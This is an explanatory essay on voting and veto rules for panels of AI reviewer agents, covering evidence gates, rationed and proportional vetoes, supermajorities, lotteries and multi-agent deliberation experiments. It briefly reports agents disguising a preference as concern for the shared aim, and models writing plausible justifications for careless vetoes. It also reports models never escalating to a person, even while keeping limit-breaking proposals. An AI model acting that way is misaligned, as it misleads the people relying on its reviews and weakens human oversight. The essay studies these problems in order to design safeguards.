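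Sociocracy is a method of running organisations through small groups called circles. According to Sociocracy For All, which teaches the method, members object when they have reasons to think that a proposal would harm their circle's stated aim. If a bakery's aim is to bake and sell healthy bread, a member can object to selling frozen ready-made products.

The wording of the aim then determines who has a veto. Suppose the testing panel's aim is to find serious faults before release. C can object to a short test that would probably miss some, but A can't object to a long one, because delay doesn't harm this aim. If the aim is a safe release this quarter, both can object. The method also assumes members want to achieve the aim, as Sociocracy For All's *Integrating objections in sociocracy* acknowledges. An agent instructed to defend one interest may present its own preference as a concern for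 the aim.

The Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, uses the rule closest to mutual veto. One qualified reviewer can veto a change to the code, and nobody can overrule them. But the veto is invalid without a technical justification, such as that the change opens a security hole. Having to write a justification probably discourages people from vetoing carelessly, but it should discourage a language model much less, because a model can write a plausible justification for almost anything in seconds. Somebody therefore has to check the justifications, and will sometimes make mistakes.

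In the earlier panel, each of five reviewers independently catches 70 percent of bad amendments and wrongly rejects 5 percent of good ones. If a checker discards four fifths of the mistaken vetoes but also one fifth of the justified ones, the panel blocks 4.9 percent of good amendments instead of 23 percent, and passes 1.6 percent of bad ones instead of 0.24 percent. This is probably worth it while half of all proposals are good. Late in the search, when perhaps one proposal in a hundred is good, bad amendments would make up 63 percent of those accepted with the checker, compared with 24 percent without it.

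### Reasons that a program can check

A program can verify some reasons, such as a claim that a plan exceeds its budget. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Fuad Ali tested such a check on a single AI reviewer. The reviewer saw a proposal chosen from seven options, along with two duties. The higher-priority duty was to respect a fixed limit, and the other was to pick the best option within it. Under unrestricted review, the reviewer's recommendation became the decision. Under an "evidence gate", the recommendation replaced the proposal only if the reviewer correctly showed that the proposal broke the limit and that the replacement didn't. Ali applied both rules to the same reviews, so only the reviewer's authority differed.

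In the spatial tasks, the options were policies at various distances from the ideal points of seven simulated parties, and the limit was a maximum distance from one of those points. In the portfolio tasks, the options were sets of public projects, and the limits were a budget and a minimum coverage for a protected group. The table shows how many percentage points the gate added to the share of decisions that were the best available. Each figure comes from 96 tasks.

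| Tasks and reviewer | Proposal already the best | Proposal broke the limit | Proposal within the limit but not the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, Qwen3-8B | +88.5 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Spatial, Mistral-Small-24B | +88.5 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio, Qwen3-8B | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolio, Mistral-Small-24B | +40.6 | 0 | −87.5 |

On the spatial tasks, unrestricted review spoiled 85 of the 96 correct proposals with each model, and the gate spoiled none. The gate protects correct proposals by design, since no reviewer can prove a violation that doesn't exist, so the informative result is how many proposals the reviewers spoiled without it. The gate also prevents reviewers from improving proposals that already respect the limit, which they were often good at on the portfolio tasks, as the last column shows.

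Which rule is better depends on what share of the proposals within the limit are already the best available. On the spatial tasks, the gate does better if that share is above 2.3 percent for Qwen or 6.6 percent for Mistral. On the portfolio tasks, the share must be above 46 percent for Qwen or 68 percent for Mistral.

This wasn't a mutual veto, because one reviewer could replace a proposal alone. The gate also put the burden of proof on the reviewer that wanted a change. In a drafting loop where vetoes need proof, the burden falls on the reviewer that wants to keep the draft, so a similar check would make change easier instead of harder. Requiring checkable proof would probably have the same weakness there, though, because a reviewer that suspects a clause will lead to abuse, but can't prove it in a way a program can check, would lose its veto.

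### Rationing the veto

In voting by veto, which the economist Dennis Mueller proposed in the 1970s, members don't have to justify a veto, but each gets only one. Every member proposes an option, and the group adds the status quo. Then, in random order, each member strikes one option. With n members there are n + 1 options and n strikes, so one option always remains and the group can't deadlock.

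Suppose reviewers A, B and C on the testing panel propose their ideals of 4, 8 and 14 weeks, and the default is 16. If they take turns in that order and each strikes the option it likes least, A strikes 16, B strikes 14 and C strikes 4, which leaves 8 weeks. The other five orders also leave 8. If the reviewers look ahead instead, they reach the same result as sincere strikes in the reverse order, which is again 8.

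Mutual veto would have stopped at a test of between 12 and 14 weeks. The rationed veto reduces the total distance from the three ideals to 10 weeks, compared with 14 for a 12-week test. But it leaves C 6 weeks from its ideal, when the default was only 2 weeks away. C could have blocked this outcome under mutual veto, but its single strike under the rationed veto removed only the 4-week option.

The rule also rewards moderate proposals. If C proposes 11 weeks instead of 14 and everyone strikes sincerely, 8 weeks still wins in five of the six orders, but 11 wins in the order A, B, C. C risks nothing by moving towards the others and may get 3 more weeks.

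The economist Hervé Moulin extended the idea to groups of voters in 1981. His principle, as *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) explains, is that any share of the voters should be able to veto the same share of the options. With n voters and m options, a group of k voters can veto

⌈mk/n⌉ − 1

options, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A group that can veto v options blocks an option if all its members prefer the same m − v others to it. The proportional veto core is the set of options that no group blocks. On the testing panel, one reviewer can veto one of the four options and two reviewers can veto two. A blocks 16, C blocks 4, and A and B together block 14, so the core contains only 8 weeks.

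The core is often much larger. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) shows that with many voters, few options and random preferences, the core contains half the options on average. The order of the strikes can then determine which option in the core wins.

Language models make it possible to apply the principle to prose, because they can supply a large pool of alternatives. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model write many statements and that randomly drawn voters then take turns striking the remaining statement they like least until one is left.

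Chooi and colleagues score a statement by its critical ε to compare this approach with others. A group with a share t of the voters can normally block a statement if its members all prefer more than a share 1 − t of the pool to it. The critical ε is how much this threshold must rise before no group can block the statement, so 0 is the best score.

In the experiment, gpt-5-mini wrote statements for 100 fictional people and ranked the statements as each person would. Each voting rule used only 20 people's rankings of 20 statements. On abortion, a closely related rule in which all voters gradually strike statements at the same time averaged 0.0008, where lower is better. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, scored 0.0108. Picking the statement with the most first places scored 0.0865, which was worse than a random choice (0.0609).

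Having a model write a compromise worked well with the mixed population, but not when all the voters were conservative. A GPT model that knew only the topic scored 0.0103 in the first case and 0.2775 in the second, where rationed vetoes still scored 0.0013. No people took part, so these results show how the rules perform on simulated preferences, not whether people would accept the statements.

A formal guarantee also requires a much larger pool. Guaranteeing an ε of at most 0.1 with 95 percent confidence requires about 10,800 statements under the formula that Chooi and colleagues prove, regardless of the number of voters.

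The protection a rationed veto gives a reviewer depends on the pool of options. If five reviewers choose among 100 versions of a policy, each can veto 19. Suppose 30 versions drop the screen-reader mode and only one reviewer cares about it. That reviewer can't veto all 30 alone, so a proposer could defeat its veto by filling the pool with near copies of a version the reviewer opposes. Chooi and colleagues therefore say the source of the statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters.

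Proportional vetoes can also leave a majority with an option it disapproves of. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) proposes a compromise that gives groups more power against options with few supporters. A tenth of the voters can then veto at least a ninth of the options, and half the voters can veto any option they all disapprove of. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes a family of rules with a setting that adjusts the balance between majority power and minority protection. Neither approach lets a single reviewer in a large group block any option it chooses.

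### Supermajorities and appeals to a person

A group can also end a deadlock by letting the other members overrule the last objector. The table compares several rules for the five reviewers described above, assuming that their errors are independent and that the person in the last row always decides correctly.

| Rule | Good amendments blocked | Bad amendments passed |
|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer can veto | 23% | 0.24% |
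| Any reviewer can veto, but a checker reviews the reasons | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| Four of five must accept | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Three of five must accept | 0.1% | 16% |
| Any reviewer can veto, but a person settles lone vetoes | 2.3% | 0.24% |

If good and bad amendments are equally common, requiring four acceptances instead of five is worthwhile unless passing a bad amendment does more than seven times as much harm as blocking a good one. If one amendment in a hundred is good, the change is worthwhile only if passing a bad amendment does less than about 7 percent as much harm as blocking a good one. A panel could therefore start with a supermajority and switch to a full veto once most amendments are bad.

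Unlike mutual veto, a supermajority rule can also make the loop cycle. Suppose five agents hold 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 hours of computing time, and four votes are enough to change the allocation. An amendment to 0, 40, 30, 20 and 10 gives four of them ten more hours each, so it passes. Four more amendments of the same kind restore the original allocation.

Sending lone vetoes to a person gives the best results in the table, but it takes up the person's time. The person would have to settle about 12 of every 100 proposals if good and bad ones are equally common, and about 3 of every 100 if one in a hundred is good. In the second case, 93 percent of the proposals that reach the person are bad, so someone who gets used to siding with the majority would approve mostly bad proposals.

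A program should decide when to call the person, because models may not do so themselves. In a follow-up experiment, Ali let the reviewers keep a proposal, replace it, or escalate it if they couldn't verify which option was better. Neither model escalated once in 288 reviews. The tasks contained all the necessary information, so a competent reviewer had no need to escalate, but both models made errors. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but also 19 of the 48 that broke the limit, and Mistral replaced all 48 correct ones.

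### Deadlines and lotteries

A deadline guarantees that deliberation ends, but what happens after it affects how reviewers behave before it. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) points out that if a majority vote follows, the majority can just wait for it. On the testing panel, B would refuse anything but its ideal of 8 weeks, because it expects to get 8 in the final vote. If the old draft stands after the deadline, the reviewers that like it can wait instead. Consensus sampling, which abstains after a fixed number of failures, likewise favours anyone content with no output.

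Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*, suggest a lottery as the fallback. Each member secretly names a consensus option and a favourite. If all members name the same consensus option, it wins. Otherwise, the group draws one member at random and adopts that member's favourite.

In their example, six of ten people favour the status quo, four favour a motion, and all ten like an amended motion almost as much as their favourite. Suppose each person values their favourite at 1, the amended motion at 0.8 and the remaining option at 0. If the status quo stands when consensus fails, the six gain by blocking the amended motion, because they get 1 instead of 0.8. With the lottery, blocking gives the status quo a 60% chance and the original motion a 40% chance, which is worth 0.6 on average to the six and 0.4 to the four. All ten therefore prefer to agree on the amended motion.

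The lottery also removes the advantage of the existing draft, but the range of results that all the reviewers would accept instead of the lottery depends on their attitude to risk. On the testing panel, the lottery would give 4, 8 or 14 weeks with equal probability. If each reviewer's loss is the distance between the result and its ideal, the only number all three accept instead is 8⅔ weeks, and A and C are indifferent between that and the lottery. If their losses grow with the square of the distance, so that they dislike extreme results more, they all accept anything from about 7.3 to 10.2 weeks.

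Heitzig and Simmons prove that if some option is at least as good as the lottery for everyone and better for someone, no group of voters can gain by abandoning a suitable consensus. The proof assumes that voters know each other's preferences and can coordinate. A single voter who prefers the lottery can still trigger it. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) shows that the basic method therefore cannot support a compromise among only some of the voters.

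Such partial agreement may be the most that large groups can reach. In one set of simulations with 1,000 voters, the largest group that preferred the same compromise to the lottery averaged 71 percent of voters when there were three options and 92 percent when there were twenty-four. A later method therefore lets voters make their support for a compromise depend on how many others support it. Heitzig and colleagues asked people to choose a method for dividing money. A sizable fraction preferred a method that uses chance, but those in the majority strongly preferred majority voting.

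For AI agents, the main drawback of a lottery is that it gives a faulty reviewer more power than a veto does. On a panel of five, an agent that refuses every compromise gets its favourite a fifth of the time, whereas under mutual veto it can only keep the draft. Heitzig and Simmons suggest that the lottery could exclude options with too little support, which would help if the other agents don't share the fault. Heitzig and colleagues recommend their methods only for frequent decisions that aren't momentous, which would include scheduling routine maintenance but not releasing a possibly dangerous system.

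### Several first drafts

A panel can also keep the full veto and run the loop from several first drafts. The Habermas Machine similarly generates many statements and chooses among them.

On the testing panel, first drafts of 1, 10 and 16 weeks might lead to 6, 10 and 13 weeks. The panel can't use mutual veto to choose among these results because all three are Pareto optimal, so it needs a second rule. If the reviewers add the default of 16 weeks and each strikes its least preferred option, 10 weeks remains regardless of the order in which they strike.

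This change shifts power from the author of any one draft to whoever chooses the set of drafts. For example, first drafts of 16, 17 and 18 weeks would all end between 10 and 14 weeks. The work also grows with the number of drafts, because each run needs its own thorough search. C again loses the guarantee of ending up no worse off than under the default.

### A fixed number of rounds

*From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) tests a system called Deliberative Collective Intelligence, which always ends after a limited number of rounds. It uses four copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash. One defines the problem, one looks for new options, one challenges them and one combines the ideas. The agents first make proposals independently, then criticise, revise and score them. The process can stop when one option scores clearly higher than the next, when a majority backs it, or when no blocking objection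 remains. If none of these happens within two rounds, a fixed procedure picks the winner, starting with pairwise comparisons.

A dissenting agent gets a minority report instead of a veto. The final record also lists unresolved objections and the conditions under which the group should reconsider. A language model scored the results out of 10.

| Tasks | Deliberative system | One agent | Unstructured debate |
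|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 tasks | 8.24 | 8.84 | 7.75 |
| Information split between perspectives (5) | 9.56 | 9.25 | 9.03 |
| Competing valid positions (5) | 8.15 | 8.87 | 8.24 |
| Software architecture (10) | 8.13 | 8.73 | 5.78 |
| Routine decisions (5) | 5.39 | 7.88 | 8.58 |

The system beat a single agent only on tasks where the solution required combining partial information. It used about 238,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task, 62 times as many as one agent. Although majority support was enough, the agents converged in only about half of sessions, and the fixed procedure picked the winner in the other 51 percent.

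The structure also did not clearly bring out more dissent. The system produced a minority report in 98 percent of sessions, and the single agent never did. But the single agent listed an average of 7.3 objections and 10.5 risks per task, compared with 3.8 and 4.3 for the system. Prakash also removed parts of the system one at a time, including the procedure that forces an ending, and found no reliable change in quality. These tests were too small to show which parts matter.

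Conditions for reopening a decision do not always solve Scharpf's joint-decision trap. In the earlier example, the reviewers' ideals fell to 2, 3 and 10 weeks under a standing 10-week rule. Reopening the discussion would change nothing there, because C could veto again. An expiry date would put pressure on C, but it might go too far. If the rule lapsed and the default became no testing, the reviewers would agree on somewhere between 2 and 4 weeks, and A would refuse to go higher.
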